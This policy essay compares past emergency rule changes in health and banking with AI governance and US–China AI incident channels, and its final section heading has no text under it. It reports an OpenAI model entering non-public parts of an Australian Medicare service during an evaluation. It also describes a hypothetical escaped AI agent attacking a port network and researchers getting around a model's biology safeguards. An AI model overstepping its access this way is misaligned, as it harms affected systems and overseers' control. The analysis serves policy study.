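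The AI dialogue looks much more like the talks China has cancelled than like launch notifications. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent wanted the dialogue to include exchanging testing methods. Either side could do without that exchange for a year. In a blockade, China would probably suspend the dialogue within days of an American convoy or a new arms sale. In Shenzhen, Xi linked Taiwan to avoiding "major disruptions" in the whole US–China relationship.

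The incident channel is more likely to survive than the dialogue, but the governments announced the two together, and the Chinese text lists them under one numbered item. An official told to suspend that item might stop answering the channel too. If no one formally closed it, the channel would gradually stop working, and no one in Washington would know whether a message had reached someone with authority.

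Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. Their main model is the 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings, along with others, in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. The agreement shows that narrow talks can resume after a dispute, but not that they will be available during one.

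### A cyber incident in the second week of a blockade

Suppose it is the eleventh day of a blockade. Taiwan has run out of natural gas, and the US Navy is loading fuel in California for a convoy. The port's scheduling computers fail. Investigators find an AI agent moving through the network and writing new attack code as it goes. The agent uses a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and runs on rented servers in Malaysia.

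The Chinese military may have sent the agent to delay the convoy. Criminals may have downloaded the model and happened to attack during the crisis. Or a Chinese security company may have lost control of the agent while using it to test customers' defences. The last possibility is plausible because in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

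The channel would be most useful if the security company had lost control of the agent and told Beijing. Chinese officials could send the addresses of the servers, a way to recognise the agent's traffic, and the time the company would revoke the agent's access. American engineers could check the addresses within minutes and see whether the agent stopped on schedule. As with the aircraft near the *Liberty*, the receiver could test the message without trusting the sender. China would gain too, because Washington would have less reason to retaliate for an attack Beijing had not ordered.

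A denial alone would barely change American officials' estimate of whether Beijing is guilty. Suppose they think guilt and innocence are equally likely. An innocent government might deny involvement 95% of the time and a guilty one 90%, so a denial would lower the probability of guilt only from 50% to about 49%. Now suppose Beijing identifies the servers and the agent stops on time. If an innocent government could do this in 40% of such cases, and a guilty one would do it in only 10% because it would be ending its own attack, the probability of guilt falls from 50% to 20%. These figures are invented, but technical help is stronger evidence than a denial whenever a guilty government could lie easily but would lose something by helping. The help must also come early, because a guilty government would lose little by stopping the agent after the convoy had missed its sailing date.

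Beijing often couldn't send the more convincing message. It would know little about criminals who had downloaded a public model. If the escaped agent belonged to a military unit, reporting it would reveal to an adversary which networks the unit used. The United States would have the same reason to keep quiet about its military systems. Either side could also send a false warning, claiming that an agent had escaped and asking the other not to respond for six hours, so that it could continue a deliberate attack.

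*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends limiting the channel to shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control, and using it routinely between emergencies. Hostile acts that investigators attribute to a state would be handled elsewhere. This is sensible in peacetime because it would stop the channel from filling up with accusations. On the eleventh day of a blockade, though, officials would have to choose a channel before anyone knew whether the port incident was hostile.

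The obvious alternative is a military line. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees such working-level links as a way to make stability last, but it describes the Chinese statement as light on details. Two channels would help only if their staff shared what they knew. Otherwise Chinese engineers might report an accident on one line while Chinese officers refused to discuss it on the other.

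Some AI incidents would not reach either line because nobody would recognise them in time. In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to a CNN report described in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. Until then, the Americans thought they were dealing with smuggling, not an AI incident. If they had asked Beijing about the cargo, Beijing would have truthfully denied that it was weapons parts, and the Americans would have had no reason to believe the denial.

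## Health rules in COVID-19 and AI rules in a new pandemic

Governments had binding rules for epidemics long before COVID-19, but in early 2020 nearly all of them restricted travel without a recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. They are still negotiating how to fix those rules. Meanwhile, AI developers have begun to limit the information about biology that their most capable models provide. A new pandemic would make these limits a greater obstacle for honest researchers, but any suspicion that someone had made the virus would give governments a reason to tighten them.

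### Travel bans and mask shortages

The International Health Regulations of 2005 bound 196 states when COVID-19 appeared. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. It may restrict travel more than the WHO recommends, but if its restrictions significantly interfere with international traffic, it must report them within 48 hours and give a public health rationale, according to the WHO's *IHR Travel & Trade Measures*. The WHO can ask a government to reconsider but cannot overrule or fine it.

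Reporting was slow from the start. The WHO first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public websites on 31 December 2019, not from a formal notification. Some Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome for more than a week before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January 2020.

More than 60% of WHO members had adopted a travel measure before the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. UNWTO (2020), the UN's tourism agency, found that every destination in the world had travel restrictions by late April. On 18 May, 113 countries had closed their borders completely, 29 barred travellers from high-risk regions and 14 quarantined them. Governments adopted 11,431 international travel measures in 2020.

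Few of the countries that restricted travel over COVID-19 explained their restrictions as the International Health Regulations (IHR) require. By 27 February 2020, only 38 countries had reported restrictions to the WHO. Many early measures were airport health checks, which may not have to be reported, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Forman and Habibi still conclude in *Towards Reimagining IHR Article 43 Travel Restrictions* that governments "almost universally failed to respect" the WHO's recommendations and often gave inadequate reasons.

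But those recommendations are not binding, and lawyers disagree about whether the travel bans broke the Regulations. The advice may also have been wrong for some countries. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few COVID-19 deaths until it had vaccinated most of its people. A government that believes a border closure will save thousands of lives is unlikely to wait for an agency that can only ask it to reconsider.

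The Regulations had little to do with trade in medical goods, which falls under general trade law. That law forbids most export bans but lets a government temporarily limit exports to prevent a critical shortage at home. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with new export bans or limits, mostly on medical supplies such as masks and gloves. Germany and France restricted mask exports in early March, even to other members of the European Union, while Italy was asking its neighbours for help. The exception suits a shortage in one country, but in 2020 almost every government could invoke it at once, which hurt the countries that had to import their masks.

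Reporting an outbreak honestly could also hurt the country that did it. South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa. An agreement on reporting AI incidents would have the same problem if a country that reported one could expect sanctions or a ban on its models.

### Repairs to the health rules

WHO members amended the Regulations in June 2024. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out their duties. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, explains that the changes became binding without ratification on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not objected by 19 July. The United States objected the day before the deadline (Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025)). A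 few other countries also objected, mainly to protect their sovereignty.

The amended Regulations still rely on persuasion. A state harmed by another's travel restrictions may request consultations, either directly or through the WHO's director-general (Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026)), but the other state faces no penalty for keeping the restrictions. On 17 May 2026 the WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and governments again stepped up travel measures (Arab News' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026)). Some of these measures were only screening, which the Regulations allow. By 17 November the WHO had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026).

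The WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic, manufacturers that take part would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it as donations. The agreement needs 60 ratifications, but no country can sign it until members finish an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which would settle what countries get in return for sharing samples and genetic data. Members have been negotiating the annex since July 2025, and *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that they still could not agree in November 2026.

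Poorer countries fear that they will hand over pathogen samples and then wait in line for the vaccines. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples for this reason in 2007. In the current talks, it told other delegations that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals. Under the African countries' model, states would keep control of their samples and data, and users would accept binding obligations early. The European Union's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible access.

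Both sides' fears are reasonable. A country that shares a sample before agreeing on terms has little bargaining power left. But if a university laboratory has to sign a full commercial contract before it can study a virus, it may lose weeks or get the data elsewhere. In May 2026, WHO member states gave themselves another year to finish the annex, and in November they reaffirmed that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). That would be more than seven years after COVID-19 began, and ratification would still have to follow.

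The United States will probably not take part. President Trump first gave notice of leaving the WHO in July 2020, accusing it of deferring to China. Withdrawal takes a year, and President Biden, who was elected during the notice period, cancelled it in January 2021. Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office, and the exit took effect in January 2026, depriving the WHO of its largest funder. His complaint had some basis, since in mid-January 2020 the WHO had repeated a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. But the agency had no power to investigate in China without China's consent, and the American exit does not change that.

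### Health software under emergency rules

In April 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell low-risk apps for depression, anxiety and other psychiatric disorders without the usual review before sale. Clinics had closed, and the agency wanted patients to have some treatment at home. The American company Akili released a video game for children with attention deficit disorder under this policy and received ordinary authorisation two months later.

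The FDA withdrew the relaxed policy on 7 November 2023, 180 days after the US public health emergency expired on 11 May. A company that had applied for normal clearance by then could keep selling its app during the review. The FDA had also let manufacturers change home monitoring devices, such as connected thermometers and heart monitors, without a new application, but it made a narrower version of that policy permanent in October 2023.

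Faster approval helps patients only if the software works. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed the models that researchers built to predict who would catch the disease, need intensive care or die. They updated the review in the medical journal BMJ until 2022. The final version covered 606 prognostic models or tests of such models, from studies that appeared by February 2021. Of these, 545 (90%) had a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study probably made the model look better than it was. Another 29 (5%) had a low risk, and the risk for the rest was unclear.

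The most common flaw was too few patients, in 67% of cases. In 56%, the researchers evaluated performance badly or incompletely. Wynants and colleagues also compared scores on the C index, which measures how often a model predicts a higher risk for the patient who fares worse. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the sound studies, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 when their developers tested them, but existing models scored 0.56 to 0.78 in separate studies. Developers had nevertheless turned 161 of the 381 new models into calculators, charts or other tools for clinics.

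Many of these models were simple statistical formulas, and hospitals never used most of them. In February 2021 the health service in England used one of the few good ones, QCovid, to add about 1.7 million people to its list of those at highest risk. Today's AI systems are far more capable than the models of 2020, but in the first weeks of an outbreak they would have the same shortage of patient data. A regulator that used Article 46 of the EU AI Act to allow hospital software into use early would have to judge it on the same limited data.

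### If the virus is natural

Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches forty countries in a month, and most airports close by the sixth week. Nobody seriously doubts that it came from an animal. Thousands of biologists drop their usual work to study it, and many find that the best AI models will not help them.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, about three weeks into the Ebola emergency, with filters that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut the blocks by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed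 blocked. The company had described the false alarms as a near-term drawback from the beginning, so the change is weak evidence that the epidemic put pressure on it.

A pandemic would cause a model's biology filter to block more harmless questions without making the filter less accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a normal week people ask the model a million harmless biology questions and a hundred dangerous ones, and that the filter blocks 2% of the harmless questions and 99% of the dangerous ones. It then blocks 20,000 harmless questions and 99 dangerous ones. If the pandemic multiplies the harmless questions by ten, the filter blocks 200,000 of them and still blocks 99 dangerous ones. Complaints would grow roughly in step with honest use, and some would come from people trying to make a vaccine.

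Researchers might overestimate how much time they would gain. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the genome's publication, but trials and manufacturing took most of the following year. OpenAI itself stresses in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that progress in biology depends on laboratories, clinics and factories. Better models could save more time against a disease with no promising vaccine design, and they might also help to plan trials. WHO (2026) called for faster research in its Ebola update of 27 November, so there is demand for such help.

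Developers would probably respond by widening trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that filters block for everyone else. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April 2026. In May it opened the model to selected American and allied government teams and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemics, including the current Ebola outbreak (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI can monitor, narrow or revoke this access and forbids work on making pathogens more dangerous. Anthropic is setting up a similar programme with the US government for its Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants (Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*).

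A company could widen access this way without suspending its safety framework. Anthropic's policy calls for controls on who may bypass the filters, but a company could approve ten laboratories or ten thousand under such controls. The danger is that the controls would erode as tired staff approve applications after a glance at a university email address. A scientific career doesn't prove good intentions either. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

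Governments might also hoard access to AI models as they hoarded masks. American companies own the leading models, and the US government helps choose who may use Anthropic's for biology. A vaccine institute in Senegal or Indonesia could have to wait behind every American applicant. OpenAI accepts applications to its biodefence programme from qualified groups anywhere, which helps as long as the US government allows it.

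A new pandemic would also disrupt the testing of AI models. COVID-19 halted nuclear inspections under New START in March 2020, but outside evaluators can test most AI models over a secure connection and would not need to travel. They would need to travel to check the locks and staff procedures that protect a model's weights, or to run classified tests at a government site. Trials of whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work would stop if the laboratory closed. A shortage of experts would be harder to manage, because the biologists who know how to test a model for dangerous knowledge are among the first people health agencies would call on. A developer with a new model ready could wait for them, or rely on older results and its own staff.

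Diplomats might keep working more easily than evaluators. Patnaik (2026) notes in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* that health diplomats in Geneva kept debating the pathogen annex in September while health authorities struggled with Ebola. But that outbreak did not close Geneva. In 2020 governments postponed the annual UN climate conference by a year and the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by more than two. Officials who work on AI rarely run a pandemic response, so they could keep meeting by video. Getting a decision from a president or prime minister would be much harder, and the new US–China talks on AI depend heavily on meetings between the two leaders.

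### If people suspect that someone made it

Suppose that in the fourth week several scientists argue that the virus looks engineered, and others publish rebuttals. A newspaper, citing one anonymous official, reports that whoever made the virus used a chatbot. Nobody can settle the matter quickly. Governments and scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory.

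Governments would act quickly on AI in a new pandemic, as the United States has already done over fears of hacking. On 12 June 2026, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic has trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

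A similar order during a pandemic could cut off the laboratories developing the vaccine, because many of them employ foreign scientists. It would not affect models whose weights people had already downloaded. If someone had used AI to make the virus, a shutdown would come too late to stop that attack, though it might hinder an imitator. Officials could still justify a shutdown for the first few days, while they found out which model was involved.

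Trusted access would help here too, because a developer that had already verified a laboratory's staff could keep their access open and cut off everyone else. Laboratories would have to sign up before the emergency, since a developer that had to verify thousands of scientists in the week of the order would face the choice Anthropic faced in June.

Officials might demand access and a shutdown at the same time. Government laboratories would want an unfiltered model to analyse the virus, and investigators would want records of who had asked about related subjects. A company could shut its model down without breaking its framework, since the framework sets minimum safeguards. Removing the filters for a government team is harder to judge, because it could be ordinary trusted access or resemble the Pentagon's demand of February 2026, depending on whether the company may still monitor the work and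 refuse some of it. The records might identify a suspect, but finding nothing in them would not rule out AI involvement, because a user could have run a model privately.

Suspicion would make international agreement harder. Chatham House finds that COVID-19 left few lasting international arrangements because its origins were contested, its experts became political targets and governments blamed one another. If a virus appeared to be engineered, all these problems would arise from the first month. If a Chinese model was rumoured to be involved, Washington might ask about it through the new incident channel, but Beijing would know that any answer could support a claim for damages or a sanction. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on national rules with their own legislatures than on common rules with a country they suspected.

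### Would the emergency measures last?

Many people who remember 2020 expect emergency access to powerful biology models to become permanent in a new pandemic. Laboratories would build their work around the models, developers would gain customers, and nobody would want to be responsible for slowing the next vaccine. Other people expect a pandemic to create overwhelming support for biological safeguards, since millions of deaths would make the danger vivid. Past emergency measures provide some evidence for each view.

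| Measure | Direction | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001 | Tighter | Still in force |
| Travel restrictions, from January 2020 | Tighter | Most governments had lifted them by mid-2023 |
| EU licences for mask exports, March 2020 | Tighter | Ended after about ten weeks |
| US policy on home monitoring devices, March 2020 | Looser | Partly permanent since October 2023 |
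| US policy on psychiatric apps, April 2020 | Looser | Ended in November 2023 |

Tying the FDA's policy on psychiatric apps to the official emergency made a difference, because the policy would lapse unless somebody argued for keeping it. Bank supervisors likewise put time limits on some of their relief in 2020. Trusted access has no such limit by default. OpenAI can revoke it, but someone there would have to decide to, and the affected scientists would object. Keeping a relaxed rule is not always a failure, though. Officials had three years to see how the relaxed policy on monitoring devices worked, and they made only part of it permanent.

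The anthrax letters are the best precedent for a surge of support. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Within a year Congress had required laboratories to register dangerous pathogens and the government to vet the people who handle them. Congress acted years before the FBI named its suspect in 2008. He was a scientist at an army laboratory and had the credentials that a trusted access scheme would look for.

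COVID-19 killed far more people but did less for biological safeguards, probably because most of the public thought it was a natural disaster or could not tell whether it was. President Trump did not order limits on research that makes pathogens more dangerous until May 2025. In *Anthropic report*, written after the company disclosed its five cases, the physician Gounder (2026) still finds gaps in the federal rules for such research and in the screening of DNA orders. Gounder also notes that Anthropic blocked the users even though no law required it to.

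The origin of the virus would matter more for AI rules than the number of deaths. After a natural pandemic, wider access to AI models would probably last, at least for established laboratories, and legislators would have little reason to think about AI. A suspected attack would more likely bring strict filters for the public and generous access for laboratories that governments trust. In either case, a company could later close a laboratory's account, but it could not recall a model if it had published the weights to speed up the search for a vaccine.

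## Bank rules in financial crises, 1847 to 2023

Governments have relaxed bank rules in emergencies since the 1840s and have usually restored them. Legislators have also tightened bank rules in response to crises, but loosened many of them within ten years. In 2023 an American bank collapsed because of a risk that supervisors had almost never included in their yearly tests.

### Three letters to the Bank of England

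The Bank Charter Act of 1844 allowed the Bank of England to issue £14 million of notes backed by government securities, and required it to hold gold for every note beyond that. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, wanted to prevent the excessive issue of notes that many people blamed for the crises of 1825 and 1837. The Act also split the Bank into one department that issued notes and another that lent money and took deposits. Huang and Thomas explain in *The ghost of crises past, present and future* that this unintentionally allowed the lending department to run out of notes when other banks came to it in a panic, even if the issuing department had plenty of gold.

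The lending department was running short of reserves in October 1847, after speculators in corn had failed and caused some of their lenders to fail too. On 25 October the prime minister and the chancellor wrote to the Bank, allowing it to exceed the limit and promising to protect it from the legal consequences. The panic ended almost at once, and the Bank never used the permission.

Much the same happened in 1866. Overend Gurney, a London finance house, failed on 10 May with debts of about £18.7 million. The next day the Bank lent more than £4 million, and it expected its reserve to fall from £5.7 million to about £3 million. Schneider (2021) recounts in *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis* that the panic eased that afternoon because newspapers wrongly reported that the government had suspended the Act. The chancellor, William Gladstone, announced a real suspension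 that night, and calm returned.

A promise could have this effect because many banks wanted notes only as a precaution. Suppose the Bank has £3 million of notes left and forty banks would each like £100,000. The last ten to ask will get nothing, so every bank hurries to be first, even if it doesn't need notes yet. Once the Bank is allowed to issue more, the fortieth bank can be sure of getting its notes and can wait. *Unto us a lender of last resort is born* (Lewis, 2016) describes the same logic among depositors, who withdraw their money because they fear that others will.

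The Bank's reserve in the following weeks supports this explanation. By 31 May 1866 the lending department had only about £415,000 of notes, a twelfth of what it had on 10 May, but the panic did not return. The Bank still stayed within the limit, partly by borrowing notes overnight from other London banks, one of which lent it between £80,000 and £200,000 each evening for three weeks.

The letter of 12 November 1857 worked more slowly. An American railway boom had collapsed, and all but one of New York's 63 banks had stopped paying out cash. The Bank of England's reserve had fallen by nearly 90%, to £581,000 (Neumann, 2016, *The Nightmare before Christmas*). This time the Bank did break the limit on notes issued without gold backing. Hansard records that the excess in the public's hands peaked at £928,000 on 20 November, about 6% of the limit. The Bank's London lending rose from £7.3 million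 on 9 November to £12 million on 27 November.

Sir George Cornewall Lewis, the chancellor in 1857, pointed out that the worst of the 1847 crisis had passed before the government sent its letter. The success of 1847 therefore makes a letter look more effective on its own than it was. In 1857 merchants had lost money in America and needed loans to pay their debts, so the Bank had to make loans as well as promise them.

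### Why the limit survived

William Cotton, the Bank's governor in 1844, later testified that he and Peel had discussed this danger while drafting the law. Peel left out an emergency clause but predicted that in a crisis "men will be found willing to assume such a responsibility". A minister who suspended the limit would have to defend the decision in Parliament without a clause that allowed it.

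In 1857 the government recalled Parliament early and asked it to indemnify the Bank. The bill confirmed the extra notes and allowed more only until 28 days after Parliament returned from its next recess. It passed on 11 December, and the Bank withdrew the last of the extra notes on Christmas Eve, six weeks after the letter. Anyone could exchange notes for gold throughout the crisis, which the Act was mainly meant to ensure.

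The terms also discouraged the Bank from using its permission to exceed the limit. The 1866 letter set a minimum interest rate of 10% and required the profits on lending above the limit to go to the public. The Bank, then a private company, could keep its profits if it stayed within the limit, so it could still gain from the panic. It earned about 38% more in the half-year to August 1866 than a year earlier. Anson, Bholat, Kang and colleagues (2017) found in *The Bank of England as lender of last resort* that the Bank's shareholders gained from its lending in these crises.

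The limit also survived because politicians could not agree on a replacement. After the 1866 crisis, neither party wanted to reopen an old dispute about how the money supply should work. Each suspension also made the next one easier to predict, and Huang and Thomas think this expectation helped calm markets in 1878 and 1890. Critics of such rescues reply that banks take more risks when they expect help. Schneider shows that the Bank partly dealt with this by refusing to promise help in advance. In 1866 it let Overend Gurney fail because the firm was insolvent.

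### Relief during COVID-19

In spring 2020 American regulators relaxed the supplementary leverage ratio, which compares a large bank's capital with its total assets and certain other commitments. Capital is the funding from a bank's owners that absorbs losses. The ratio treats safe and risky assets alike, which became a problem when customers moved their savings into banks.

Suppose a bank has $50 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets, so its ratio of capital to assets is 5%. Customers deposit another $100 billion, and the bank places it with the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The ratio falls to about 4.5%, although the new asset is as safe as any. To prevent this, regulators temporarily let banks leave Treasury securities and deposits at the Fed out of the calculation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Allow Temporary SLR Change to Expire* (2021). Banks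 lobbied to keep the exemption, but it ended on schedule on 31 March 2021.

The Federal Reserve (2021) promised at the time to seek comments on permanent changes that would not weaken capital requirements overall. In December 2025 regulators permanently lowered a stricter version of the ratio that applies to the eight largest American banks. The requirement for their holding companies fell from 5% to 3% plus half of a surcharge based on the bank's importance, so a bank with a 2% surcharge now needs 4%. The end date had worked as planned, but it could not stop regulators from loosening the rule separately in calmer times.

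Two other relaxations from 2020 lasted longer than first intended. One was a delay to the Basel standards, the minimum bank rules that central banks and supervisors from the main economies negotiate and then have to adopt at home. In March 2020 the standards' governing body postponed the last part of the current set, Basel III, by a year to January 2023. The United States had still not adopted that part at the start of December 2026.

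The European Union first used the general escape clause in its budget rules in March 2020. The rules aim to keep government deficits below 3% of national output and debts below 60%. In a severe downturn, the clause let governments depart from the usual path back to those limits, but it set no end date. The European Commission planned to end the relief after 2022, but extended it to the end of 2023 after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices rose. By spring 2024 the EU had replaced part of the old rules, so governments did not return to exactly the same system.

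| Relief | End date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England's note limit, 1857 | In the indemnity law | The Bank withdrew the extra notes after six weeks |
| US leverage ratio, 2020 | 31 March 2021 | Ended on time; a permanent cut for the largest banks followed in 2025 |
| Last part of Basel III, 2020 | New start date of January 2023 | The United States was still waiting to adopt it in December 2026 |
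| EU budget rules, 2020 | None at first | Lasted through 2023, and revised rules followed |

### The stress test of 2009

In early 2009 nobody outside the large American banks could tell how much they would lose on bad mortgages. Investors who could not distinguish sound banks from weak ones avoided both. In late February supervisors began to examine the 19 largest bank holding companies together. These companies held two-thirds of the banking system's assets, according to Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

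Each bank had to estimate its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 in a recession worse than most forecasters expected. The supervisors assumed that the economy would shrink by 3.3% in 2009 and barely grow in 2010, that unemployment would average 8.9% and then 10.3%, and that house prices would fall by 22% and then another 7%. They compared the banks' estimates with one another and with the supervisors' own estimates, then worked out how much capital each bank needed to keep lending to the end of 2010.

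On 7 May supervisors published the results for each bank by name. Newspaper headlines collected by the research blog beSpacific put the possible losses at up to $599 billion. Ten of the 19 banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total, including almost $34 billion for Bank of America. Those ten banks had until 8 June to submit a plan and until 9 November to carry it out, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment* (2009).

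Publishing such figures might have started a run on the ten banks, but it did not, largely because the Treasury had offered to supply any capital that a bank could not raise privately. The offer itself did much to calm the market, as similar offers had in 1847 and 1866. Investors could buy shares in a weak bank without fearing that it would collapse before it found the rest of the money. In *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program*, Geithner (2009) stressed that the results would let markets judge the banks for themselves. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that by November the ten had added more than $77 billion of the type of capital that best absorbs losses. The Treasury closed the programme without investing anything through it, though one firm, the car lender GMAC, soon got more public money from another fund.

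The Fed also credits the published results with raising public confidence, though it was assessing its own test. The test's separate effect is hard to measure because bank shares had begun to recover in March and other rescue measures were in place. The scenario assumed lower unemployment than the 9.3% average for 2009, but a far larger fall in house prices than occurred.

Europe's experience suggests that publishing stress test results is not enough. In July 2010 European supervisors announced that 84 of 91 banks had passed a stress test and that the other seven needed only €3.5 billion in extra capital. The two main Irish banks passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, mostly because of its banks. Investors had doubted the test from the start because the scenario looked mild, and several governments were too weak to support their banks.

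### Tighter rules after 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board within seven months to coordinate financial rules, but gave it no power to compel anyone. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Fed to set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion of assets. The standards covered capital, ready cash, yearly stress tests and plans for closing a bank in an orderly way if it failed. The Basel Committee published the first version of Basel III that December, and countries phased it in from 2013 to 2019.

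Legislators and regulators wrote most of the new rules in about two years, while the memory of the crisis was fresh, but banks had much longer to comply. The long transition was meant to protect lending, because a bank that must raise its capital ratio quickly in a recession may do so by cutting loans. It also gave opponents time to argue for weaker rules. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for the stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the next year the Fed relaxed many of the requirements for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which lent mainly to technology start-ups and their investors, was about to grow into that range.

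### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing scenario

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. The Fed then raised rates very fast from March 2022, which reduced what those bonds would sell for. Suppose a bank buys a ten-year bond for $100 that pays $1.50 a year, and soon afterwards similar new bonds pay $4.50. The old bond will sell for only about $76. The bank can avoid the loss if it holds the bond for the full ten years, but not if it has to sell because depositors want their money now. On 9 March 2023 SVB's customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

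Only the Fed's 2013 and 2015 stress tests had included sharply rising interest rates, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023). The others mostly repeated the pattern of 2008, a recession in which inflation and rates fall. In the Fed's February 2022 severe scenario, inflation stayed under 2% until 2025, according to Fortune's *Fed's stress tests failed to stop banking crisis* (2023), but actual inflation passed 9% in June 2022.

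SVB had not taken even that test. Under the rules before 2018, it would have faced its first supervisory stress test in 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Under the looser rules, its first test was due in 2024. But an earlier test might have been falsely reassuring, because interest rates fall in the Fed's usual scenario, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

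A stronger rule on ready cash would probably have done more. The old rules would have required SVB to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed estimates that SVB had 91% of the required amount in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of about $14 billion. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, had concluded that SVB would have met the requirement easily. The Fed's estimate is more reliable because it is based on the detailed figures that SVB reported to its supervisors. But even a bank that fully met the requirement could not have survived withdrawals as large as SVB's.

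People disagree about how much the 2018 changes mattered. The Fed concluded in its review that they weakened the rules for a bank like SVB. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* objects that the review blames the changes instead of inflation and the Fed's own rate rises. Both accounts also criticise SVB's managers and the supervisors. SVB repeatedly failed its own cash tests from July 2022, and its managers responded partly by choosing easier assumptions. Supervisors had found weaknesses in risk management years earlier but still rated the bank's management "Satisfactory" in 2020 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

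The government stopped the run from spreading by guaranteeing all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit of $250,000. The Fed also offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value, even though the bonds' market prices had fallen. It stopped making these loans a year later, as planned.

### Looser capital rules since 2025

The bank failures of 2023 have not produced another Dodd-Frank Act. In July 2023 regulators proposed a version of the remaining Basel III rules that would have raised required capital by about 9% at banks with more than $100 billion of assets. Banks fought the plan, and regulators never adopted it. In March 2026 they proposed a much milder version, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls the second full attempt to adopt standards from 2017. According to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), the Fed's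 head of supervision expects a final vote in December 2026, more than 18 years after Lehman failed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) estimated in April that the changes since 2025 would together cut required capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank, if regulators adopted them all unchanged. Supporters argue that capital is an expensive source of funds and that banks could lend more if they needed less of it. But the cuts could also cause more banks to fail in the next crisis. Even after the cuts, American banks would have to hold far more capital than in 2008.

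### What AI rules could borrow

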